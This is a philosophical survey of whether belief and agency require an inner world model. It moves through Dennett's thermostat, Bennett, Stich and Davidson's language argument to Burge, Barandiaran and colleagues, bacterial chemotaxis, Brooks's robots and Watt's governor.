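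In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to predict it. Ten years later he admitted that he had invited the relativist reading and withdrew it. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether the stance would predict the thing's behaviour is a fact about the thing. This answers the charge that belief is relative to the observer, at least in its crude form.

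Two sets of beliefs and desires might predict a person equally well, and Dennett accepts that there would then be no further fact about which set she really had. He thinks this hardly ever happens with anything as complicated as a human being. Millhouse (2022), in *Really Real Patterns*, proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short computer program can do the interpreting. This test should count against interpretations that depend mostly on the interpreter's ingenuity.

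### The enriched thermostat

Dennett's test, as described so far, doesn't specify what a believer must have inside. But he argues that a system needs a great deal inside to pass it, and he supports this by imagining improvements to a thermostat.

Dennett thinks it is too generous to grant an ordinary thermostat even half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, because the thermostat has no concept of a room or a boiler. With different attachments, the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, one can say it believes that the A is too F, where what A and F stand for depends on what the device is connected to.

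Now suppose an engineer gives the thermostat an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that people can tell it they are cold. She adds some geographical information, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can infer that it is probably somewhere cold. She also gives it the jobs of choosing the fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping.

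With each addition, the thermostat's inner states have more possible causes and effects. The state that once only closed a switch can now result from a sight, a remark or an inference, and can lead to a purchase or a repair. Each addition also makes the device harder to use for anything else, so nobody could now connect it to a water tank and expect it to work as before. In any given state, it works properly only in very particular surroundings, and if someone moves it to new ones, it will detect the change and adjust its state to suit them. When a system is tied to its surroundings this closely, people say that it contains a representation of them.

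For a representationalist, the woman believes that there is milk in the fridge because something in her stands for the milk and guides her. Dennett reverses this order of explanation. He says we first discover that the intentional stance works on something, and then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations. A state is a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour of an intentional system. On his view, then, something in the woman stands for the milk because it helps her behave in ways that make sense for someone with beliefs about milk.

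An agent's internal workings still matter on this view. A general-purpose eye needs very complicated machinery behind it, and so does the ability to buy fuel sensibly. Dennett can therefore accept that every creature with rich beliefs has a rich inner model. He denies only that the model is what makes the creature a believer.

Dennett also sees "no magic moment" in the transition from the thermostat to a system that really represents the world. The thermostat represents very little, a household robot would represent more, and a person is tied to her surroundings in so many ways that only a near-copy of Earth could replace them without her noticing. Earlier, Morgan and his opponents disagreed about whether the thermostat's metal strip stands for anything. Dennett thinks it does, minimally, and that its state is about a particular boiler only because someone attached it to that boiler.

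Dennett thought that some version of Fodor's inner language, in which each belief has its own part in the inner machinery, would probably turn out to be right. Engineers often find that making a machine slightly more capable multiplies its complexity, and the brain must have some efficient way to avoid this. Language is the only system of representation we know that is flexible enough. But he regarded this as a guess about brains. If it were wrong, people would still have beliefs, because the pattern that the Martians missed would still be there.

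### Bennett's unity condition

Many readers objected to counting the thermostat as a believer. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), written before Dennett's essay was published, the computer scientist John McCarthy was happy to include it. He compared the thermostat to the number 1, which is not very interesting by itself, and thought a theory that excluded it would be like a number system that started at 2.

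The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who called himself Dennett's ally, wanted to exclude thermostats from the things that have beliefs. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he points out that we can describe what a thermostat does in two ways. One is that it tries to keep the room close to 68 degrees. The other is that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. The second description covers everything the first does and mentions no goal. Bennett says that when a single mechanical account like this is available, the account in terms of belief and desire is false.

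His "unity condition" generalises the point. An observer may attribute beliefs and desires only where they unify a range of behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looking for food may run, dig, climb, swim or keep still, in response to various sights, smells and sounds. A chemist could in principle explain each episode more deeply than a psychologist could, but the episodes have a common feature, which is that the animal had evidence that a certain movement would get it food. Someone who sees this can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit "somehow".

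Bennett uses "a single mechanical account" to mean a rule that links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. Such a creature has no beliefs about food. A chameleon catching flies looks more like a believer, but it would also lack beliefs if the fly's position determined its tongue's movement in some simple way. Dretske's chicken probably lacks them too, since one kind of sight always makes it back away. The honeybee has a better claim to belief. It usually responds by flying, but it may do so because it remembers a place or has followed another bee's dance, and Bennett allows that an animal with one kind of movement can have beliefs if the evidence that prompts the movement is varied enough.

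Donald Davidson and Christopher Peacocke objected to Bennett's condition. Davidson took it to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs when a scientist discovered how it worked. Bennett replied that the condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, even if nobody knows of it. Peacocke thought it wrong to deny thoughts to a creature just because it had only one way of catching flies. Bennett was content to deny thoughts to such a creature if it also had only one kind of cue.

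The condition also helps decide what an animal believes or wants. Suppose a monkey gives an alarm cry when a leopard is nearby. It may want the others to climb trees, or it may want them to believe that a leopard is near. The second reading requires evidence that the monkey also cries when the others have no reason to climb, for instance because they are already in the trees, but could use the information in some other way.

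Bennett thought that, with a test like this available, Dennett should stop talking about a "stance", because the word made him sound less of a realist than he was. Things can meet Bennett's own test to different degrees, but the thermostat doesn't meet it at all.

But it does not bring back the representationalist's requirement. The creature with 400 separate reflexes, one for each combination of information and desire, would pass easily, because Bennett welcomes a pattern that depends on thousands of mechanisms. Block's lookup table would also pass. Bennett rules out the thermostat because its behaviour is too simple, and never asks whether it has a model.

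### Dispositions without an interpreter

Schwitzgebel's account of belief also disregards a believer's inner workings, but it requires neither an interpreter nor an assumption of rationality. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) started from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's dispositional account of belief and stressed dispositions to feel and think as well as to act. The woman who believes there is milk in the fridge, for example, is also disposed to conclude that there is some in the house.

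Such dispositions hold only if nothing interferes. Someone who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous may keep quiet in front of a friend who has just bought a pair. No one could list all the dispositions that go with a belief. Schwitzgebel suggests that the same person might even wear plaid dungarees to put off a suitor, and people who understand the belief can see at once that this fits it.

His example of aliens with unfamiliar insides showed that he does not think a particular architecture is necessary for belief. He argues that it is not sufficient either. A person could have inner workings as much like ours as possible, yet never avoid plaid dungarees, never think less of anyone for wearing them and never agree that they are ugly, even though nothing is holding her back. It would be strange to insist that she finds them hideous because of how her mind is built.

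Dennett would look for the interpretation that best predicts the driver who forgets that the bridge is closed. Schwitzgebel treats the driver as an in-between case of believing. He counts allowing such cases as an advantage over representationalism, which has trouble with beliefs that come and go gradually.

In a 2016 blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, he wrote that he would abandon his view if scientists found the one structure that a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school. He conceded too much, because this is hard to reconcile with his argument about aliens. If a creature without that structure could still believe the same thing, finding it in every human parent would show how human beings come to have the belief, not what the belief is.

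### Inner models and ascribed beliefs

*Models, Beliefs, and Agents*, a set of online notes, takes a middle position. It holds that an agent must have an inner model to control anything, but that beliefs belong to the model an observer makes of the agent. On this account, the immune system models pathogens but has no beliefs. An inner model would then be necessary for agency but not for belief.

The notes require too little of an inner model. Their example is a thermostat's mapping from temperature readings to actions, which is a policy, and everything that acts has a policy. The notes use a theorem about control to show that agents need models, but if a policy is enough to count as a model, every agent has one by definition and the theorem isn't needed.

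Crane defends a more careful version. He thinks that people use propositions to model minds, much as the physicist Ernest Rutherford used the solar system, which was better understood, to model the atom. Suppose someone says that a dog believes a cat went up a tree. The dog surely does not think of the tree as a living thing made of wood, as the speaker does. But the proposition still picks out something about how the dog sees its situation, and the description can be true without capturing everything.

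Crane says that the dog's outlook is real even though our description of it is only a model, just as atoms are real even though the solar system is only a model of them. This improves on the notes, which treat belief as an optional way of talking about the agent. Crane's view is still not representationalism in Fodor's sense, because he sees no reason to think that there are sentences in the brain.

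### Irrational believers

People who reason badly are a problem for the view that believers are things we can predict by assuming they are rational. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little change. If the boy were perfectly rational, he would have to believe that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or be a cheat. Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't very good at sums yet. Psychologists who study reasoning errors say similar things about adults, and what they say would make no sense if only perfect reasoners had beliefs.

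Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. One, the "hard line", is that talk of belief breaks down when people are irrational. In *True Believers*, Dennett takes something like this line about people who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. He says there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, just as nobody can draw a proper wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. This is plausible for extreme cases, but the boy at the lemonade stand is not an extreme case.

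Dennett also argued that evolution would have made creatures mostly rational. Stich replied that evolution favours useful beliefs, which need not be true or well founded. An animal that once fell ill after eating something may do best to treat all similar food as poisonous, even if most of it is harmless.

The "soft line" starts from perfect rationality and lowers the standard until the predictions improve, allowing for bad memory or weak arithmetic. McCarthy had suggested something similar. A person who notices that an alarm clock runs slow can predict when it will ring without opening it, and she can often predict human failings in the same way. Dennett was uneasy about this at first, comparing it to adding a rule to chess that permits a certain number of illegal moves. He later agreed that people learn many such generalisations about each other, but insisted that people add these to a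 basic framework of rationality.

Stich prefers the soft line but doubts that the ideal plays any part in it. He thinks we measure other people against ourselves. When we say that someone believes it will rain, we mean that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "It will rain." He supports this with examples of two factory workers. Oscar, an engineer, fails to stop a dangerous operation because deriving the warning sign from his data required a theorem that nobody proved until six months later. Otto has memorised an instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. He sees it flash but does nothing, and later explains that it never occurred to him to act. A perfect reasoner would have made neither mistake, yet we readily excuse Oscar, because we can imagine failing as he did, and suspect Otto of hiding something.

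Stich seems right that perfect rationality is the wrong standard, but Dennett can drop that standard and keep the intentional stance, because a pattern can have exceptions. Stich's alternative treats beliefs as inner states that cause behaviour, and he accepts that there would be no beliefs if the brain turned out not to be organised in the way this assumes. Dennett designed his view to avoid that risk. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) supports Dennett on this point, arguing that there is too little reason to think that beliefs are inner causes, or that ordinary people assume they are.

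Dennett conceded that we would change our minds about some "people" if they turned out to be puppets controlled remotely by Martians, and this concession is harder to explain. Stich points out that the puppets would be just as predictable as before, so predictability cannot be all that matters. A defender of Dennett could say that the pattern is real but that the beliefs behind it are the Martians'. That seems right, but it means looking past the behaviour to what controls it. It does not mean looking for a model, since carrying a detailed map that its controllers ignored would not make a puppet any more of a believer.

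Stich also doubts that anyone knows what a creature "ought" to believe. When a fly passes, a frog might believe that there is an insect to its right, that there is food there, or that a flick of the tongue will put something tasty in its mouth. No theory of rationality determines which of these it ought to believe, and the frog, unlike a person, can't say which it means. Crane could accept all three as partial descriptions of the frog's outlook. Bennett would reject all three if the frog's tongue works as simply as the chameleon's might. Dennett's thermostat example suggests that the frog has too few connections with its surroundings for any one of the three to be correct.

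## The view that belief requires language or the idea of being wrong

Unlike a person, a frog cannot say whether it takes a passing fly for an insect or for food. Some philosophers think this difference is so important that animals without language have no beliefs. On their view, even a good inner model of the world would not be enough for belief, because an adult human also talks about what she thinks and knows that she might be wrong. Donald Davidson gave the best-known arguments for this view in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982).

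Davidson agreed that we can often explain what a dog does by citing beliefs and desires, and that we have no better general method. But he denied that this shows the dog has beliefs or desires. Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles may have no better explanation of a missile's path than that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes it is going the right way. That person has good grounds for saying so, but is wrong. The better explanation is that the missile's designers wanted to destroy the aeroplane. Davidson admitted that animals behave far more like us than missiles do, and that we often have no better explanation of their behaviour, so he had to show what a creature without language lacks.

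### Malcolm's dog

The philosopher Norman Malcolm imagined a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't notice, and barks up at the oak's branches. People watching from a window would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost certainly be right.

Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Davidson asked whether the dog then thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. With people, such questions usually have answers. A woman can believe there is milk in the fridge without believing there is milk in the oldest appliance in the house, even if the fridge is the oldest appliance. It is hard to see what would count as the dog believing that the cat went up the oak but not that it went up the oldest tree in sight, or the reverse.

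A defender of Malcolm could make the weaker claim that the dog believes, of that oak, that the cat went up it, without saying how the dog thinks of the oak. Davidson replied that the dog must still think of the oak in some way. If it thinks of the oak as a tree, it needs some general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water, have leaves and can burn. It doesn't need any particular one of these beliefs, but a creature with none of them has no beliefs about trees.

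Davidson also argued that only a largely rational creature can be irrational. If a belief gets its content from its logical relations to other beliefs, then a creature whose states had no logical order would have no beliefs at all, not even foolish ones. On this view, a snail is neither rational nor irrational. But he thought these points made it only probable that thought requires language.

### Fido's bone

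Stich (1979) considered a similar case in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* A dog, Fido, sees his master bury a meaty bone and digs in the right place. It seems obvious that he believes there is a bone there. But Fido knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would ignore the collarbone of a blue whale and might chew a plastic bone coated in flavoured soya protein, and nobody could explain the difference to him. If a person knew this little about bones, we would not say that he had beliefs about them.

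The philosopher David Armstrong thought that psychologists might one day discover what concepts a dog such as Fido has. Stich imagines that they have a complete list of the shapes, textures and molecules that make Fido treat something as a bone. They still cannot say that Fido believes there is a bone in front of him. Nor can they say he believes there is an object with those geometrical and chemical properties, because he knows no chemistry. Stich thinks we can state a creature's beliefs only if it shares many of our own beliefs about the same subject. Davidson had required a background of mostly true beliefs, but they did not have to be the same as ours.

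Stich held that the ordinary concept of belief doesn't settle whether dogs have beliefs, and he quoted his young son's answer: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." In his account, the concept requires a belief to interact with perception and desire in a certain way and to have a content that someone can state. The states of people around us have both features, but a dog's have only the first. If we call the dog's states beliefs, we can't say when they are true or whether the dog reasons well from them. If we don't, we must also deny beliefs to a future scientist whose theories differ too much from ours for us to state them.

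Carruthers, in *On Being Simple Minded*, replies that a thought can exist even if nobody else can have it. Some of Einstein's thoughts may have been too difficult for everyone else. We can describe an ape's thought from the outside, by saying that she believes of the termites in a mound that they are there, without knowing how she conceives of termites. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, is more hopeful that we can put an animal's belief into words. If we knew which things dogs and people can each tell apart, we could describe Fido's belief at length and cancel the misleading implications of "bone". Stich's point about chemistry rules out such a description only if the description has to use concepts that Fido has.

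People also describe each other's beliefs only roughly. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, borrow an example from Schwitzgebel. A boy comes home from school in tears, and his mother says he thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. This explains the tears even if he doesn't know that the teacher is Mexican. No two people have exactly the same beliefs, so if ascribing a belief required a perfect match, we could never say what anyone else believed. These replies show that a belief can have content even when that content is hard to state.

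Starzak and Newen add that we can find out whether an animal has beliefs before we know what they are, by seeing how flexibly it uses information. A piping plover fakes a broken wing to lure a predator away from its nest. It can learn that a particular person is harmless, but when it recognises a predator near the nest, it always responds with the same display. An animal that could use such information in new ways would be closer to having a belief. Their account develops Sterelny's idea of decoupled representations and makes belief a matter of degree.

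### Brandom's parrot

Producing the right words is not enough either. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), the philosopher Robert Brandom compares a person who says "That's red" with a parrot trained to make the same noise whenever it sees something red. The two may be equally reliable, but responding reliably to something does not require a concept of it. Iron reliably rusts in wet places, and nobody thinks it has the concept of wetness. The person knows that a red thing is coloured and is not green, while the parrot doesn't know what follows from its remark or what would count against it. Brandom concludes that the parrot does not have the concept of red.

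The parrot is a good counterexample to the idea that covariation is enough for belief. But it doesn't count against Fodor's view, which requires that a believer can draw conclusions from what it has stored. To show that belief needs a public language, Brandom has to add that a person who makes a claim takes on a commitment that others can ask her to justify.

An animal might draw some conclusions without being able to justify them. Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that animals can act for reasons that are bound to certain contexts. A monkey might work out which of two others ranks higher from how each behaves towards a third, but be unable to reason in the same way about the sizes of fruit. Such a monkey would know some of what follows from its information, which puts it between the parrot and the speaker.

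### Davidson's main argument

Davidson's main argument does not depend on whether we can state what an animal believes. It has three premises:

1. A creature that has beliefs must have the concept of belief.
2. A creature that has the concept of belief must grasp the difference between true and false, and so between what it believes and what is the case.
3. Only a creature that can interpret the speech of others can grasp that difference.

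It follows that creatures without language have no beliefs. Davidson thought they would have no desires or intentions either, since these depend on beliefs.

To support the first premise, Davidson imagined believing that there was a coin in his pocket and then finding the pocket empty. He would be surprised, and surprise takes more than having a belief and then losing it. He must also notice that what he believed differs from what he now finds, and so believe that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. He added that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises of this kind.

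The example shows at most that surprise requires the concept of belief, not that belief itself does. A creature could be wrong and then stop being wrong without thinking about the change. For example, a machine that chooses by model-free learning corrects its stored values after each unexpected reward without having any concept of belief.

Davidson would not have counted this as recognising an error. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, quotes Davidson's remark that toilet training a child is like fixing a bathtub so that it doesn't overflow. The training improves the child's behaviour without teaching the child that the old behaviour was incorrect. Couto applies this to vervet monkeys. Young vervets sometimes give the wrong alarm call and adults then seem to correct them, but we cannot tell whether the adults have noticed a mistake or are just reacting.

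This distinction is real, but Davidson still has to explain why a creature must know that it can be wrong in order to be wrong. One possible reason is that otherwise nothing determines what its mistake was. The teaching notes *Donald Davidson* give the example of a male wasp that tries to mate with an orchid shaped like a female wasp. The wasp has made a mistake if it is trying to produce offspring, but not if it is only trying to copulate, and nothing about the wasp determines which it is trying to do. Malcolm's dog is easier to interpret. If the cat mews from the maple and the dog runs to it, we have good evidence of what the dog had got wrong.

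Davidson also discussed Arthur, a "superdog" invented by the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur comes from another planet, has no language and lives alone. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal and hammers it, but it will not bend. He paces, then sits still for fifteen minutes, staring ahead. Suddenly he jumps up, builds a much bigger fire, heats the metal again and manages to bend it. Davidson agreed that if Arthur was surprised, he had beliefs and could reflect on them. But Arthur has never interpreted anyone's speech, so Davidson had to deny that Arthur was surprised, whatever his behaviour suggested.

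### Infants

Davidson accepted that neither a week-old baby nor a snail is rational, though the baby will probably become so. Older infants are harder for his view to explain. In *Davidson on Believers* (2015), Roskies points out that "the concept of belief" can mean several things, and argues that on each reading at least one of Davidson's premises is false or unsupported.

On the most demanding reading, a child has the concept of belief only if she understands that someone else can believe something false. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, describes the standard test. A puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out, and while he is away his mother moves it to a cupboard. Five-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the box, but children between three and four say the cupboard. Children of two or three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and few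 people would deny that they believe it. If they lack the concept of belief, belief doesn't require it. Other experiments suggest that infants of fifteen months, who can hardly speak, already expect people to act on false beliefs. If that is correct, the concept doesn't require language. Roskies concludes that Davidson is wrong whether or not young children have the concept.

However, children might acquire the concept as they learn to talk and still fail Maxi's test at three because they find it hard not to point to where the chocolate really is. Researchers trying to repeat the infant findings have had mixed results, so the evidence does not rule this out.

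On the least demanding reading of "concept of belief", a creature has the concept if it can register that the world is not as it took it to be. Karen Wynn put a toy behind a screen in front of five-month-old infants, then added a second toy. When she lowered the screen, they looked longer if there was only one toy. Roskies takes this to be surprise without language. Davidson could say that the infants noticed a mismatch but did not think that they had been mistaken. But if noticing a mismatch is enough for the concept of belief, any animal that checks its expectations against its senses has the concept. Roskies suspects that Davidson's argument is persuasive because readers take "concept of belief" in a weak sense in the first premise and a strong one in the last.

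### Learning from others that one can be wrong

Davidson supported the third premise with an analogy. A person who could not move would know the direction of things around her but not their distance. If she could move, she could take a second bearing and work out the distance. Davidson thought a creature similarly gets the idea of an objective world only when it and another creature respond to the same thing and to each other, and can compare their responses through language. He called this triangulation. He admitted that he could not prove language was the only way to get the idea, but said he could think of no other.

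Roskies makes two objections. First, two creatures can respond to a thing and to each other without speaking, as when they hunt together. Second, an infant cannot compare her responses with her mother's unless she already takes her mother to be part of the world outside herself, so the idea of that world cannot come from triangulation.

Fellows (2000), in *Animal Belief*, also finds Davidson's argument inadequate but defends its conclusion differently. Fellows argues that a believer must be able to tell a change in her beliefs from a change in the world. A woman who finds no milk in the fridge, for example, can ask whether someone has taken it or whether she was wrong to think there was any. According to Fellows, this requires thinking about what would have been the case, which only language makes possible. But an animal could treat the two cases differently without words. It might stop trusting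 a smell that had misled it, for example, but keep trusting its memory of a place from which another animal had taken the food.

In *Rational Animals*, Davidson stated outright that a creature without language cannot have thoughts. Couto thinks that Davidson was only a sceptic, who held that we can never confirm that animals think. Davidson did call his own argument in "Thought and Talk" "a proposal we need not accept". Scepticism fits his arguments better than it fits his stated view.

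### The speaker as the paradigm

If Davidson is right, a better inner model will never be enough to make an animal a believer. A honeybee could have a complete map of its surroundings, predict the result of every flight and update the map after every failure. It would still have no beliefs, because it would lack the idea that the map could be wrong. The clearest example of a believer would be an adult speaker rather than an agent with a map. A language model would be a hard case for a different reason from the bee, because it produces sentences but may not share a world with the people who read them.

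On this view, a model of the world may be necessary for belief but is not sufficient, and Davidson's argument does not show that it is necessary. According to Couto, Davidson thought that studying the brain was irrelevant to understanding the mind. He looked for the contents of thoughts in how speakers interact with each other and with the things around them.

One could also accept that a believer must have the idea of being wrong but deny that this idea requires language. Arthur and some apes might then have beliefs. Belief would still require more than a world model, because a world model need not represent the agent's own beliefs as things that can be false. The woman at the fridge meets this requirement even if she usually reaches for the milk without thinking about her beliefs, since Davidson required only that she be able to think about them in this way.

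## The view that agency comes before any model

Davidson thought that desires and intentions depend on beliefs. If he was right, a creature without beliefs wants nothing and does nothing on purpose. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers usually start from human intentional action and then struggle to say anything positive about simpler kinds of action. An amoeba hunting another single-celled creature probably intends nothing, but it seems to be doing something, whereas a pebble rolling down a beach is not. Some philosophers therefore start from the amoeba and treat acting as more basic than believing, which only some agents can do.

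Even people often act with a purpose without thinking about why. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill 2001) describes someone who notices that the last bus is about to leave and starts running. She may be trying to reach the door in time, or hoping the driver will see her and wait, but she probably hasn't considered which. On one account of such cases, which Butterfill finds in Ruth Millikan's work, a person's reasons depend on the function of her action. Suppose Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. Her liking lilies is one of his reasons if such gifts have worked in the past because the recipients liked lilies. If function can settle an agent's reasons, perhaps very simple creatures have reasons too.

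### Burge's primitive agents

The philosopher Tyler Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, argued that single-celled creatures such as amoebae and paramecia can act. He started from examples that seem active in themselves, such as swimming, eating and hunting. A paramecium that swims is doing something, just as a fish is. Burge described action in general as coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its "central behavioral capacities" and not just from one of its parts (quoted in Pollon 2019, *Agency in the Natural World*). He used this description to exclude coughing, sneezing and shivering, which he regarded as reflexes, though useful ones. He also excluded a deer's freezing in the headlights, because he thought this shuts down the deer's capacity to act.

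Such creatures can act well or badly for themselves. An amoeba that closes around its prey and then lets it slip out has hunted badly. Burge called such standards natural norms, because they apply to a creature whether or not anyone is aware of them. The magnetic bacteria shipped to the southern hemisphere also do badly by such a standard, since they swim into oxygen that harms them. We can say this without deciding whether their magnets misrepresent anything.

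Burge did not think that amoebae perceive. A review of his book *Origins of Objectivity* explains that he distinguished perceiving from merely registering information through the senses. According to *Burge on Perception and Representation*, a blog post about one of his talks, he counted a state as a representation only if scientists cannot explain how it forms without mentioning the conditions under which it would be accurate. A white plate looks white by lamplight and in sunshine, although very different light reaches the eye, so vision scientists have to explain how people get the plate's colour right. But scientists can explain why an amoeba moves away from light just by describing what the light does to it.

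Pollon objects that Burge never explained what "central" means. In an animal it might refer to the central nervous system, and in a paramecium to the nucleus. But Pollon argues that on any straightforward biological reading, all behaviour counts as action, including coughs and sneezes. If we instead adjust the reading to fit Burge's examples, it relies on the representational states he wanted to do without. A defender could say that Burge offered examples and left the details to later science, but Pollon replies that no discovery could then show Burge was wrong.

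This is a good objection to Burge's description, and it is even stronger for bacteria, because they have no nucleus. Pollon also accepts that single-celled creatures act, and the objection doesn't count against that idea. He suggests that the simplest actions are movements towards the place that best meets several needs, which may conflict. His examples are a single-celled alga that swims in response to light and the water flea *Daphnia*, which moves up and down in the water each day.

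### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, try to say what kind of organisation makes something an agent. They set three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A cell does this by building and repairing its own membrane. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone uses them together.
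- **Asymmetry.** The system actively changes how it interacts with its surroundings, rather than just undergoing their effects.
- **A norm.** It makes these changes in relation to a standard of its own, by which they can succeed or fail.

A kitten warmed by its mother benefits by its own standard, but the warming is the mother's action, not the kitten's. A person with Parkinson's disease produces her own tremors, but they aren't directed at anything, so they aren't her actions either. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

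Asymmetry is the hardest to define. Barandiaran and colleagues consider defining an agent as the source of energy for what it does, but the wind supplies most of the energy for a gliding bird's flight. They also consider identifying the agent as the main influence on what happens, but someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it are in nearly the same physical situation for most of the way down.

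Their solution is that an agent modulates its interaction with its surroundings. Let S be the state of the agent and E the state of its surroundings. Each affects how the other changes:

dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

Both equations also depend on background conditions, called p, such as the solid ground under the diver's feet. For a limited time, the agent's own state changes some of these conditions, so that Δp = H(S). The diver's muscles push her off the edge, and then gravity takes over. Someone who slips falls in the same way, but without using her muscles to push herself off.

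The full definition starts from a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, helps keep at least one other going, and would run down if isolated. Such a network is an agent if it adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of its own processes. The definition includes nothing about beliefs, predictions or models.

On this view, the candle beside the thermostat creates a problem for the people in the room but not for the thermostat, because the thermostat's parts do not keep each other going and the householder chose the temperature. Most robots are in the same position. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, however. They think that a network of habits, for example, might sustain itself in the required way. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran 2025) traces a path from the simplest self-maintaining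 cells to human autonomy.

Linking action to self-maintenance makes self-destructive actions hard to explain. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, but stinging looks like an action if anything a bee does is one. Barandiaran and colleagues could say that the sting helps to maintain the colony, because they allow for self-maintaining networks at a social level. But the bee did the stinging, and this reply suggests that the agent is the colony.

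### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. It moves in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and sets off again in a more or less random direction. It is too small to steer by comparing the concentration of food at its two ends. Instead, it tumbles less often when the concentration is rising:

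1. Molecules of a nutrient, such as the amino acid aspartate, attach to receptors on the cell's surface. The higher the concentration, the more receptors have a molecule attached.
2. These receptors make an enzyme inside the cell less active. The enzyme activates a messenger protein that causes tumbling, so the cell now tumbles less.
3. While the enzyme is less active, small chemical tags called methyl groups build up on the receptors. They gradually make the enzyme active again, even though the nutrient is still there.

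The number of molecules attached to the receptors depends on the present concentration, and the number of methyl groups depends on the concentration over the last few seconds. The rate of tumbling depends on the difference between the two. In a simplified model, the cell tumbles at the rate r − k(c − m), where c is the present concentration, m is the record of recent concentrations, r is the cell's usual rate of tumbling and k is its sensitivity. The record catches up with the present concentration according to dm/dt = (c − m)/τ, where τ is a few seconds. When the bacterium swims towards food, c stays above m, so it swims for longer before tumbling.

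Suppose the cell swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last two seconds on average when it heads straight towards the food and one second when it heads straight away. On average, it gains 40 micrometres on a run towards the food and loses 20 on a run away. It therefore drifts towards the food, although nothing in the cell selects a direction.

Some of this counts as a model in the weaker senses. The attached molecules covary with the present concentration, and the methyl groups covary with recent concentrations. More methyl groups go with higher concentrations, so there is also a little mirroring, as Morgan found in nearly every detector. But the cell cannot use its record offline, because the record affects tumbling only in combination with the present reading and is out of date within seconds. Nothing in the cell predicts what concentration it would meet if it tumbled, so it has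 no world model.

The bacterium has no map either. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it cannot sense its own movement through space, only rising and falling chemical concentrations. If an experimenter held it still and added food to the water, it would sense the same changes as if it had swum towards the food.

It is harder to say whether any of these states can be false. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that resemble aspartate but that it cannot digest. As with the magnetic bacteria, one can say either that the receptors falsely indicate food or that they correctly register a useless chemical. Calling the state false adds little, because on either description biologists can explain what the bacterium does, and it is doing badly by its own standard.

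Barandiaran and colleagues add in a note that an agent's regulation must come from the system as a whole, not from a part that follows a fixed rule regardless of the agent's condition. The chemical pathway just described looks like such a part, because it can draw the cell towards a useless chemical. The bacterium in their example adjusts its swimming to its metabolism, and *E. coli* does have another receptor that responds to its energy supply. But a bacterium that relied only on the first pathway might not be an agent by their definition.

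### Brooks's robots and Watt's governor

Many early robots built a detailed model of the room, worked out a plan and then carried it out. They were slow, and they did badly when things moved. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described robots built in layers, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. On one robot, the bottom layer moved it away from nearby obstacles, the next made it wander and a third sent it towards distant places, all without a central map to direct them.

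Another of the robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers, and its arm then pulled back. A person could therefore hand it a can and the arm would still pull back, because the robot kept no record of whether it had been reaching for one. Brooks's general advice was to use the world as its own model, by looking again instead of remembering.

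Brooks rejected the kinds of representation then usual in artificial intelligence, and explicit representations of goals, but he allowed "partial models of the world". He is often read as rejecting representations altogether, and the historical survey *Intelligence without Representation*, which borrows his title, quotes his later complaint that this was a misreading. A later robot from his laboratory, Toto, stored a map of landmarks so it could find its way back to them. The robots are good evidence that moving skilfully through a room takes much less modelling than engineers had assumed, but not that it takes none.

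The philosopher Tim van Gelder offered a simpler device as an example of control without representation. Early steam engines drove a flywheel, which had to turn at a constant speed even when the load or the steam pressure changed. James Watt connected the flywheel to a rotating spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the flywheel speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

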